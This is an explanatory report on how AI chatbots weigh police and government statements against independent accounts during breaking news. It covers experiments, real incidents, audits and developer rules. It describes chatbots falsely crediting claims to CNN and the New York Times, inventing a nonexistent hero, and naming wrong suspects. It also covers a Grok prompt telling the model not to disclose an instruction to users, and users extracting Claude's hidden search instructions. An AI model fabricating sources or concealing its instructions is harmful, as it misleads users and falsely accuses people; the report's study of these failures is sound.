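A chat assistant has more options than these models did, because it can describe both accounts and name the source of each. The models Naphade tested detected contradictions between documents about 90% of the time, so the difficulty seems to lie more in how models respond to a conflict than in detecting it, at least when they must give a single answer.

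### When the official account is also the most copied

In the tables about Sarah Kim, repetition worked against the government. After a police shooting, repetition and official status usually favour the same account. The police statement comes from an official source and fills most of the pages that a search returns, so a model may favour it for both reasons without any new evidence. Nobody seems to have measured the combined effect, but it would be surprising if the two cancelled out.

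This bias does little harm when the claim is about a road closure. A model that believes the highway authority over a driver's post will usually be right, and extra copies only make it more confident in a true claim. The bias is much more dangerous when police say a man pointed a gun, because a model that responds mainly to the type of source would give that statement about the same weight as a police statement that a road is closed. The earlier likelihood ratios illustrated that the statement about the gun can be far weaker evidence.

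Some evidence suggests that models can adjust how much weight they give a source to suit the subject. When Khan and colleagues asked models to choose research papers, the models favoured the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% for computer vision papers. They adjusted less for news outlets. It is also easier to recognise that a medical journal is outside its field than that a police force has a stake in how a shooting by one of its officers is explained.

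Repetition can also lead a model to favour a false claim over an official source that is right. In Southport, many posts gave a false name for the attacker before the police said it was wrong. A model that retrieved ten of those posts and one police correction could favour the false name, despite its preference for authorities. The same can happen when a police force revises its own account on day 3, because articles based on its first statement may still outnumber those based on the new one.

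Models may also fail to recognise an official source by its social media account. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Police forces often post their first statements on X, and a model might not connect the account with the force. Khan and colleagues also warn that an impostor could use a trusted organisation's name.

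Developers' tests could miss these problems. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) scores the sources in a model's answer by type and by whether they are state-controlled outlets such as RT or Xinhua. It does not count government websites that publish official records as state-controlled, which is reasonable for a register of births. But the score does not account for whether a source has a stake in what it reports or whether several sources copied one another. An answer that cites a police release and five newspaper versions of it could therefore score well on sources.

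### Can developers correct this?

Telling models to be fair has mostly failed to reduce their bias. Khan and colleagues instructed models not to favour any news source, but this had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. When Dai and colleagues asked for unbiased answers and citations, the left-leaning bias grew in nearly every case.

More specific instructions do somewhat better. Schuster and colleagues told models to work out which sources supported each answer, assess their credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the repetition effect, but restored the original ranking only in the largest Llama model. In the numerical test, asking models to rate an outlet before revising their answer raised the correlation between reliability and revision to 0.09, which is still very low. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name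 Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results from an automated search for a prompt that reduces the bias, so the wording may matter a great deal.

Instructions seem to work best when they tell the model what to look for. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-Nano to choose between sellers on Amazon, telling it to prioritise price raised how often it picked the cheapest from 48% to 70%. For breaking news, "find out where each article got this claim" might similarly work better than "be neutral", but this is a guess because nobody has compared the two instructions on conflicting news reports.

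Reasoning step by step has helped only to a limited extent. In Naphade's experiment, it changed the average answer by less than half a percentage point, although the models reasoned only after giving a first answer. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models medical questions with wrong hints from people of varying expertise. The models deferred more to people with more apparent authority, and reasoning only partly undid this.

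Developers could instead change what the model sees. Removing outlets' names reduces the political lean, but Dai and colleagues advise against it because the names help distinguish reputable journalism from unverified pages. In coverage of a police shooting, it would also hide which sources have a stake in the story. Naphade recommends removing duplicates, shuffling the documents and deliberately retrieving dissenting ones. These steps are promising, but duplicates are hard to identify in real search results. Two articles with the same quotation may have copied one press release, or their reporters may have interviewed the same witness.

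The most successful remedy for repetition so far involves further training. Schuster and colleagues used two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. They left one copy, the teacher, unchanged and trained the other, the student, to give the same answers whether or not a claim appeared twice. The training minimised this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

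D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the student close to the original model when nothing is repeated. The second penalises the student when a repeated table changes its answer.

The researchers trained the student model on claims from newspapers and individuals, added an instruction to consider credibility, and then tested it on claims from governments and social media accounts. When a government claim conflicted with a repeated claim that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the student kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government. When the government claim conflicted with a social media claim, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, but the preference for the government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

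This is good evidence that training can reduce repetition bias, at least in one small model and with neat tables. In the invented shooting, the training would solve only part of the problem. Five copies of the police statement would count for little more than one, but the model would still favour that statement over the bystander's account, because the training preserves the model's original ranking of sources.

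To reduce deference to authority, Kumar and Chopra identified a pattern in the models' internal activity that accompanies an endorsement from a source, and subtracted it while the models were answering. In four of five models, this cut agreement with wrong sources by tens of percentage points, with no detectable loss on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. An assistant answering breaking-news questions would need a more selective version, so that it could still believe the police about a closed road while doubting what they say about a gun.

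## What has gone wrong when chatbots answered during breaking news?

In the experiments, models were given both accounts and mostly favoured the official or the repeated one. During real breaking news, chatbots have often failed before comparing accounts, because they answered without searching, found mostly rumours, or could not tell what a picture showed. In several of the best-documented errors, the chatbot rejected a true official statement, which is the opposite of what models tended to do in the experiments. Companies rarely explain individual errors, so outsiders usually have to infer the cause from the answer.

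### Answers from old memory

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and denied that the United States had invaded Venezuela. Perplexity also rejected the claim and suggested that such reports came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

Wired called these answers "expected behavior", because the ChatGPT version it used had training data only up to September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disputed this explanation in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff alone can't explain both answers. More likely,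 ChatGPT searched the web for the Tow Center but not for Wired.

AI companies don't disclose how their software determines whether to search the web, but searching costs them money and slows the answer. A Perplexity spokesman told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted less computing power to it. The Tow Center considers such failures a product defect, because the companies advertise live search and users can't see which questions will trigger it. The Tow Center's view is more convincing than Wired's explanation, at least for a plain question about current events.

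Chatbots sometimes answered wrongly even after searching. In a test that the Indian news site Republic World (2026) published on 5 January, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. ChatGPT found reports of it but described them as speculative and rejected the premise of the question.

Some initial doubt was reasonable for a model whose training data ended in 2024, because the capture of a sitting president would have seemed very improbable. The US government's announcement should have removed most of that doubt. Governments have an incentive to announce victories, but the US was unlikely to claim a capture that Maduro could disprove by appearing on television.

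Answers that cite sources can also contain outdated information. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the full report on the broadcasters' study, journalists asked assistants in late May 2025 who the pope was. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis at least once, although he had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, found that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading story. An assistant that did this on day 3 of the invented shooting could mix the police's first statement with their revision and attribute to them an account that nobody had given.

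### Rumours that reached the answer

A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah on 10 September 2025. Over the next two days, many people on the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, what had happened. CBS News found ten Grok posts that named the wrong suspect before the authorities released the correct name, and a dozen posts from the day after Kirk's death that described him as alive.

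One of the people Grok accused was supposedly a registered Democrat from Utah. According to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, Grok credited the identification to outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, neither of which had made it. The man was a 77-year-old retired banker who lived in Toronto. The false attribution to well-known newsrooms made a rumour look like a corroborated report. The wrong name in Boston in 2013 gained credibility in much the same way.

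Chatbots also dismissed official statements that were true. Grok called the FBI's reward offer a "hoax". Perplexity's automated account on X described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement on Kirk's death was fabricated. The FBI decides whether to offer a reward, so its announcement was about the best evidence possible that the offer was real, and a search of its website could have confirmed it.

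S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State, told CBS News that chatbots base their answers on what is likely rather than on reporting, and may pick up doubts about a death if enough people express them. Some users were claiming that the shooting was staged and the video AI-generated. But a model that relied only on its training data would also have described Kirk as alive, so the error could have come from either source.

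Google's AI Overview made a different mistake late on the day after the shooting, when it identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the person the FBI was looking for. Many articles presumably mentioned both, and the overview may have merged them. Google replied that its systems might have misinterpreted web content or missed context, and that the vast majority of queries on the subject returned accurate answers. The error was gone by the next morning. Perplexity said it never claims to be 100% accurate and that its bot on X lacked the latest improvements. It later removed the bot.

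Conservatives also complained that chatbots misstated the motive for Kirk's killing. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, asked chatbots for a recent American assassination motivated by right-wing ideology, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity named Kirk's. The evidence suggests the opposite, since the accused gunman had written "fascist" on a bullet and complained of Kirk's hatred. The question probably contributed to the error by assuming that such a killing had occurred, but a careful assistant would have questioned that assumption.

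Chatbots can also pick up rumours from reputable newspapers. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users claimed that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. They shared a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 that showed a plane icon above Iran on a route flown by the Luxembourg airline Cargolux. Talbot and Olson (2025) looked up the flight numbers for a report in *AI False Claims Monitor*, published by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. None of the flights had entered Iranian airspace, and both Cargolux and Flightradar24 confirmed this.

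By then the British newspaper The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had reported the claim. Six days after it first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. Perplexity's account on X cited "multiple credible reports". These reports seem to have relied on the same misread flight data, so they were no more independent of one another than the five articles about the invented shooting.

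Restricting the chatbots to well-rated outlets would not have prevented this error. NewsGuard gives The Telegraph 75 points out of 100 and News.com.au 100. The best source was the airline. It had a stake in denying that it flew arms to Iran, but its denial deserved weight because anyone could check it against the public flight history.

The Star also mentions, without details, that researchers found chatbots making errors about the fighting between India and Pakistan earlier in 2025.

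### Misread pictures

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish festival on Bondi Beach in Sydney. A video showed a passer-by, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestling a gun from one of them. When users asked Grok about the video, it described the clip as an old viral video of a man climbing a palm tree and suggested that it might be staged, according to AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025). AAP's *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack* adds that Grok described a branch falling and damaging a parked car. Grok also misidentified another scene from the attack as cyclone footage, and corrected itself only when a user pressed it.

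Official and independent accounts agreed here. The video showed what Ahmed did, and the premier of New South Wales, Chris Minns, publicly called him a "genuine hero", but Grok contradicted both. Information Age reported that Grok also repeatedly credited the act to an "Edward Crabtree", who does not exist. A chatbot that cannot interpret a clip could still search for what officials and reporters have said about it, which would have been enough in this case.

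Other people may treat such answers as evidence. After the Bondi attack, users who claimed that an injured survivor was an actor shared a reply in which Grok described an authentic photo of him as "staged" or "fake". After Kirk was killed in Utah, people asked Grok to sharpen the FBI's photos of the suspect. The results distorted his face and clothes, and a county sheriff's office reposted one before warning that it appeared to be AI-enhanced. An assistant that cited the sheriff's office for the suspect's appearance before that warning would have presented AI output as official information.

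Chatbots also often misread pictures during the US and Israeli war with Iran in 2026. In a trial that began that February, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about circulating claims. Grok and one Gemini model took a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral for a real one. ChatGPT, Grok and another Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. Grok also mistook a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia for one in Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences.

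One video showed a fire near Glasgow Central Station. Grok misidentified it as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said it showed a fire on a named street in Tel Aviv on 26 October 2024 and was first posted by the Israeli outlet N12. One Gemini model also called it old footage from that month. The date, street and outlet in ChatGPT's answer are much weaker evidence than they would be from a police spokesman, who would risk far more if they proved false. They still make the answer seem more trustworthy than Grok's because a reader could check them.

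### Officials against witnesses in Minneapolis

After the killing of Renee Good in Minneapolis, federal officials, who had a stake in the matter, gave an account that conflicted with bystanders' videos. One ChatGPT answer about the shooting became public because a user posted screenshots of it and Katie Miller, a former Trump aide, attacked it as "dangerously woke".

The Daily Beast's *MAGA Goon Rages at ‘Woke’ ChatGPT Take on Mom’s Slaying* (2026), written from the opposite political side, quotes the answer. ChatGPT cited "available video and reporting" and wrote that agents had escalated a chaotic stop, given conflicting commands and fired as Good tried to leave. It added that the agent who pulled the trigger was responsible.

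ChatGPT was right not to treat the official account as established, and the later analysis of the footage supports much of ChatGPT's description. But it stated Good's intention as fact, and footage can show a car moving without showing why the driver moved it. The sentence about responsibility may mean only that the agent fired, which nobody disputes. But if it means that he was to blame, ChatGPT had decided within about a day a question that prosecutors had still not decided in September. The quoted lines also leave out what the government said, although the full answer may have included it.

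Unlike the models in the tests with invented sources, ChatGPT did not favor the government over other sources, perhaps because many pages already described the videos. A single screenshot can't show how often other users got similar answers, or what this user had asked before.

Grok caused harm in the same case by inventing a face for the officer, who wore a mask in the bystanders' videos. Users asked Grok to remove the mask, but a chatbot cannot recover the face underneath. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* traces the resulting image, which circulated within hours. People appear to have run it through facial recognition software, according to Gizmodo, and a false name spread. A gun-shop owner in Missouri with that name received a flood of messages on Facebook. He did not work for ICE and had long hair, unlike the face in the image.

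Well-documented cases of a chatbot stating a disputed police or government account as fact are harder to find, but they aren't necessarily rare. Many people notice at once when a chatbot says that a dead man is alive. But if it repeats a police claim in the first hour that a man pointed a gun at officers, its answer matches the newspapers, and few people have a reason to save it. By the time the police revise their account, the chatbot's answer has probably changed too. Collections of embarrassing screenshots therefore contain far more cases of chatbots dismissing true facts than of chatbots accepting false official statements, whichever error is actually more common.

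The EBU's journalists caught milder cases because they read ordinary answers as well as notorious ones. When Belgium's RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy, and left out that two changes to the constitution had allowed him to stay so long. Copilot presented a politician's praise of NATO, from an interview with Czech radio, as fact.

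Perplexity also answered that, "according to" Georgia's public broadcaster, Elon Musk did not give a Nazi salute. The broadcaster had published nothing on the question, and its editors pointed out that a lack of coverage is not a denial.

### What the audits counted

In the EBU study, still the largest systematic test, the broadcasters asked four assistants the same 30 questions in 14 languages in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of fact from opinion, editorialising and context, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers overall, but the rate was 72% for Gemini and 24% or less for each of the other three assistants.

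Chatbots did worse on changing stories. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake and 46% of those about why the US had bombed Yemen, compared with 9% for how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. The earthquake was two months old by then, so the chatbots had trouble even with a story that had stopped developing.

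The study is an imperfect guide to ordinary use because each question came with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reports where possible, which most people would not add. The EBU suspects that this instruction led Gemini to falsely present text as quotations from a broadcaster. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, because assistants reduce their traffic and they want more control over how AI companies use their work. However, they published many of the faulty answers with their objections, so readers can judge those for themselves.

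NewsGuard instead checks whether chatbots repeat false claims that are already spreading. In June 2025, the 11 chatbots it tested repeated the false claim in 28.5% of 330 answers, refuted it in 60% and declined to answer in 11.5%. Two months later, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) put the share of false answers at 35%, up from 18% in August 2024.

| Answers to NewsGuard's questions | August 2024 | August 2025 |
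|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Refuted the claim (the remainder) | 51% | 65% |

Chatbots repeated more falsehoods and also refuted more of them, because they had stopped declining to answer. Among the answers they gave, the share that were false rose from 26% to 35%, so accuracy fell, but by less than the headline figure suggests. NewsGuard's June audit counted refusals as failures, but the EBU worried that assistants refused only 0.5% of its questions. The EBU's view makes more sense for an event an hour old, because "nobody has confirmed this" can be the best answer.

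Differences between chatbots in these audits may not mean much. In August 2025 Claude repeated 10% of the false claims and Gemini 16.67%, according to The Decoder. If each chatbot gave 30 answers, as in the June audit, Claude gave three false answers and Gemini five.

The January edition of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a failure rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots. NewsGuard chooses new claims each time, so the rate may have fallen from 35% only because the claims were easier. NewsGuard's public summary of the newest edition, the May edition published on 8 June 2026, gives no failure rate.

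Full Fact's trial comes closest to the conditions of breaking news because its reporters questioned the models just before publishing each fact check, when there was often no finished correction to find. They wrote a neutral question about each claim and asked it again after publication. Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months, 33 before its articles appeared and six after. Several of the 33 involved more than one model, so counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers.

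| Model | Entries among the 33 in which it was wrong |
|---|---|
| Grok | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't convert these counts into error rates. It also asked about claims that professional fact-checkers had found worth checking, which makes its questions harder than typical ones.

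OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the programming interface (API) rather than the ChatGPT that consumers use, and had often given the models links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The second objection matters for the misread pictures, because a model that cannot open a link may have only the text of the post to go on. It should then say that it hasn't seen the picture, and failing to do so would be more a lack of honesty than an error in reading the image.

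Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date and that the developer channel did not represent how most people use its AI. The two 2.5 models were out of date, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was from Google's newest generation during the trial, and it appears in seven entries. Google also said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tested it. Google ran that check after Full Fact contacted it, by which time Full Fact had presumably published its corrections. X did not respond.

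Full Fact's second round of questions suggests that chatbots can correct their mistakes once a fact check is published, but in the first hours of an event none has been written yet. Every model that had accepted a fake photo from a Ryanair flight gave the right answer after the fact check went online. Grok and one Gemini model also used Full Fact's work to correct their answers about AI-generated images of Earth from a Moon mission, but two other Gemini models did not.

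A later test was more favourable to chatbots. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. Researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true, and put them to six chatbots with web access in mid-July. The chatbots refuted the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. AI summaries in search engines did worse than the search results, and Microsoft Bing's summaries left the stories unchallenged more than half the time.

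NPR counted an answer as a success only if it opened with a correct reply or a challenge to the false premise, analysed the claim accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI told one user that a French magazine had reported on thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. The magazine had not reported this, and the story came from a video that imitated its branding. Meta AI did mention that it could find no official confirmation, but not until the sixth paragraph, and NPR did not count the answer as a success.

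Google disagreed with the method. It said the questions were rare and that many answers marked as failures gave useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft replied that its answers were based on search results. The questions that NPR showed to Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary.

The most recent figures come from the US midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report on a study of seven AI tools. In October 2026, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Officials should be easy to trust on these questions because election authorities set the deadlines. The chatbots still got many wrong, so deferring to the right authority does not help if the assistant finds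 an old page or none.

The chatbots also ranked differently on the voting questions. Claude, which had the lowest rate of false answers in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of them, compared with a tenth for ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. A chatbot that resists viral falsehoods is evidently not always good at finding current official information, and neither test alone justifies recommending a chatbot for breaking news.

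### How old are the models in these tests?

The EBU study used the free versions of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, and Gemini, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models were about a year and a half out of date by December 2026. Full Fact used ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, and NewsGuard tested ChatGPT-5.2 in January and May 2026. OpenAI's leading public model is now GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google has moved to Gemini 4. People who use free versions may get a smaller model, and Full Fact notes that outsiders can't tell which version a given user has.

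There is some evidence that answers have improved. The BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers in its own first round in December 2024, and in 37% in its part of the 2025 study. It used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, so the real improvement may have been larger. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and did not fall at all for ChatGPT and Perplexity.

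The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have followed. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the figures from October 2025 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The 45% figure therefore describes free assistants in mid-2025 reasonably well, but it is a poor estimate for today's assistants.

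### Does any audit test the choice between accounts?

None of these audits measures whether a chatbot gives an official statement the right weight against an independent report. The EBU's journalists came closest, since they checked whether each answer attributed claims correctly and whether it left out relevant perspectives. But they did not record whether a source was official or had a stake. An answer could pass on accuracy and sourcing if it repeated a government's death toll and linked to a newspaper that had printed it.

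NewsGuard's audits contain only false claims, so a chatbot that rejected everything, including the capture of Maduro, would get a perfect score. The NPR test involved governments with a stake in the story, such as Russia's, whose allies falsely blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russian forces had shelled. Every chatbot challenged that claim. ChatGPT also flagged that figures for a petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Breaking news requires this kind of tracing. But all 15 stories were false and came from rivals of the United States, so the test could not show whether a chatbot would be equally sceptical of a false statement from the US government, or would believe a true one from Iran's.

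Other researchers look at sources instead of answers. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026) examined which outlets ten AI systems surface when people ask about news and politics in Hungary. This approach can reveal a preference for pro-government outlets, but it doesn't show whether a system relied on the right outlet for a particular event. Anthropic told NPR that Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed or sources conflict. No public audit checks how reliably it does this while an event is unfolding.

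A suitable test would include equal numbers of official statements that later held up and official statements that failed. With 20 of each, a chatbot that always accepted the official statements would be right about 20 of the 40, and so would one that always rejected them. Only a chatbot that could tell the two groups apart would do better. Researchers would also have to score answers against what was public at the time, since a chatbot that attributed the gun claim to the police at hour 1 gave a good answer even if the claim proved false.

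The main obstacle to studying these failures is that researchers would have to save search results and chatbot answers in the first hour of dozens of events, before knowing which official statements would turn out to be wrong. If they start after the police have changed their story, they cannot reproduce the original conditions, because the web the chatbot searches already contains the correction.

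## What do AI developers tell their models about official sources?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document on how their models should act. Both documents set general standards of evidence, but their rules on honesty and objectivity don't rank governments above or below reporters as sources. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has used short lines in Grok's system prompt, which it rewrote several times in 2025, to tell Grok to be suspicious of the media.

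### Anthropic: evidence before rank

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". An official claim therefore deserves more weight only to the extent that officials are more likely to be right about it.

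The word "positions" suggests settled views, such as a health agency's advice on diet, more than a press release written an hour after a shooting. The clause allows Claude to depart from an official statement but doesn't specify when it should. Claude must also avoid too little confidence, so it would break the same rule if it doubted a sheriff's evacuation order without a good reason.

The rule against creating false impressions may matter more in breaking news. Claude must not mislead people, even through technically true statements, selective emphasis or implication. The Minneapolis police's first press release about George Floyd's death would fail this standard even if every statement in it was accurate.

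The constitution also condemns "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or to placate people. Whether an answer is cowardly depends on the reason for it. If a model says "It isn't clear yet whether he was armed", a user cannot tell from that sentence alone whether the evidence is thin or the model is avoiding an argument about the police.

On political topics, Claude should by default be even-handed, use neutral terms and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Companies that build products on Claude can change these defaults, but they cannot have it give users false information that could deceive them.

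The constitution also mentions press freedom in its guidance on judging whether someone is using power legitimately. Claude should ask whether elections, courts and a free press can hold them to account. Askell and Carlsmith use this test to decide what Claude should refuse to help with, but they don't apply it to how far Claude should believe a government that no one can contradict.

### Anthropic's search instructions

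Anthropic's system prompts deal with news more directly. In versions published in late 2025, Anthropic told Claude to be especially careful to search when asked about events such as deaths, elections and major incidents, to present its findings even-handedly, and not to be overconfident about whether search results were valid. The instruction to search addresses errors like ChatGPT's denial that US forces had captured Maduro. The other two are sensible, but they don't help Claude choose between conflicting results.

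In 2025, users extracted what appears to be a copy of Claude's longer, unpublished search instructions. Under these instructions, Claude should prefer original sources, such as company blogs, peer-reviewed papers and government sites, to pages that repackage them, and should skip forums unless they are specifically relevant. The copy is unofficial, and the wording may have changed since.

If the copy is accurate, this instruction has mixed effects when the news is a police shooting. Reading the police department's own release is better than reading five rewrites of it, because this makes it clear that there is only one source. But the release comes from a favoured type of site, while a bystander's video may first appear in a social media thread that looks much like a forum.

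### OpenAI: reliable sources and proportionate attention

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has more detailed rules and many sample answers. It tells ChatGPT to base factual answers on evidence from "reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. When a topic has several perspectives, ChatGPT should describe the significant ones fairly and give them attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

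OpenAI's example of a factual question is whether the Earth is flat. Acceptance, evidence and reliable sources all support the same answer, so the model doesn't have to decide which matters most. OpenAI does not define "reliable" in this rule or explain whether a police force that is usually right counts as reliable when it describes its own officer's conduct.

OpenAI also forbids its models from avoiding a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial. It reasons that refusing to discuss a polarizing event "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Its example is a question about Tiananmen Square. An acceptable answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre and mentions that China censors discussion of them. OpenAI rejects both a refusal and an answer that describes the square's ceremonies and cultural heritage without mentioning the killings.

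The OpenAI sample answer closest to breaking news is about a fictional takeover. If a user asks why Acme wants to buy another company, the model should pass on what reports suggest, offer other possible reasons, and add that neither company has officially confirmed anything. OpenAI marks it as a violation to state a motive as fact or to just say that everything is speculation.

Waiting for official confirmation works well for a takeover, because a company knows its own plans. In the invented shooting, the official confirmation arrives first and comes from the party with a stake. A model that learned to wait for confirmation from the Acme example could treat "police confirmed" as settling the matter. This is a realistic worry, because a "verified" source overturned many correct answers in Kumar and Chopra's test.

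OpenAI's rule against lying is stricter and treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie by omission. The facts in an answer also should not change with the phrasing of the question, so "Was he armed?" and "Why did the police murder an unarmed man?" should get the same account of whether the man was armed.

The Model Spec also ranks sources of instructions, from OpenAI's root rules down to retrieved web pages, which have no authority by default. An interior ministry's page has no more authority to instruct ChatGPT than a blog does, but the ranking covers only instructions, so the model still has to judge how credible each page is.

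Developers who build on OpenAI's models can override the objectivity rule. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model complies, although users may not know about the instruction. A police union could presumably commission a chatbot that argues for the police account, subject to OpenAI's separate policies against deception. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI doesn't allow outside customisation to introduce biases or omissions that could make it harder for users to form informed opinions.

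These quotations come from the 27 October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates. The update of 18 December 2025 mainly added principles for users under 18. The update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for a question such as "Why did he point a gun at the officers?" The notes list no change to the rules on reliable sources or controversy, but they mention small unspecified edits, so the current wording could differ.

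Product updates can also affect how a model presents a disputed claim. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would give fewer unnecessary caveats and use less "overly declarative phrasing". These goals can easily conflict in breaking news, because removing a caveat such as "police say" makes a sentence more declarative.

### xAI: distrust of the media

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". It is the earliest known line in the prompt about which sources to trust. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

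Musk showed his own view of the press that same month by posting a screenshot in which Grok called the tech news outlet The Information "garbage" and praised X as raw, unfiltered news. Columbia Journalism Review notes that when NBC News asked Grok similar questions, Grok repeatedly described The Information as well regarded. At the time, xAI had no formal relationships with publishers, unlike OpenAI and Perplexity.

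In May 2025, an unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI responded by publishing its prompts. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a Verge article copied on TechYes, reports that the prompts instructed Grok to be extremely sceptical. The table lists the main instructions on sources from then on.

| Date | What xAI told Grok |
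|---|---|
| May 2025 | "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" |
| About 6 July 2025 | For current events, find diverse sources representing all parties, and assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased |
| 11 July 2025 | Do not blindly trust secondary sources such as the mainstream media |
| Mid-July 2025 | Base answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok |
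| December 2025 | For controversial questions, search for sources representing all parties or stakeholders, and assume that subjective viewpoints from media are biased |

The May line covered authorities as well as the media, so it gave Grok a reason to question a police force or a ministry. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the early July line came after Musk had complained about Grok "parroting legacy media". The July line singled out the media and did not mention officials, so a model that followed it closely would discount opinions about the police from a newspaper but not from the police themselves.

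In the July prompt, xAI also told Grok that there was "no need to repeat this to the user", as Willison recorded. A reader would therefore not know that the answer rested on an assumption of media bias. OpenAI's rule on omissions favors disclosing such an assumption, at least when it changes what the reader would conclude.

Grok began posting antisemitic remarks on 8 July. Willison at first suspected the lines in its prompt about media bias and making "politically incorrect" claims. xAI instead blamed instructions not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. One of those instructions was missing from the prompts xAI had published, so the public record of Grok's instructions was incomplete at the time.

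The mid-July instruction followed a different problem. Users had noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before answering controversial questions, including ones about Israel and Gaza. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that the model identified xAI as its developer and so searched for the company's or Musk's views. The prompt had not told it to do this, so a model can evidently favour its developer as a source without being instructed to.

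The December wording comes from an unofficial copy of the Grok 4 prompt, posted by the user pre63 on the code-sharing site GitHub. No authoritative copy of a 2026 version seems to be public, but xAI's marketing suggests no change of direction. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) reports that Musk and X promoted Grok 4.20 in March 2026 as the least "politically correct" chatbot.

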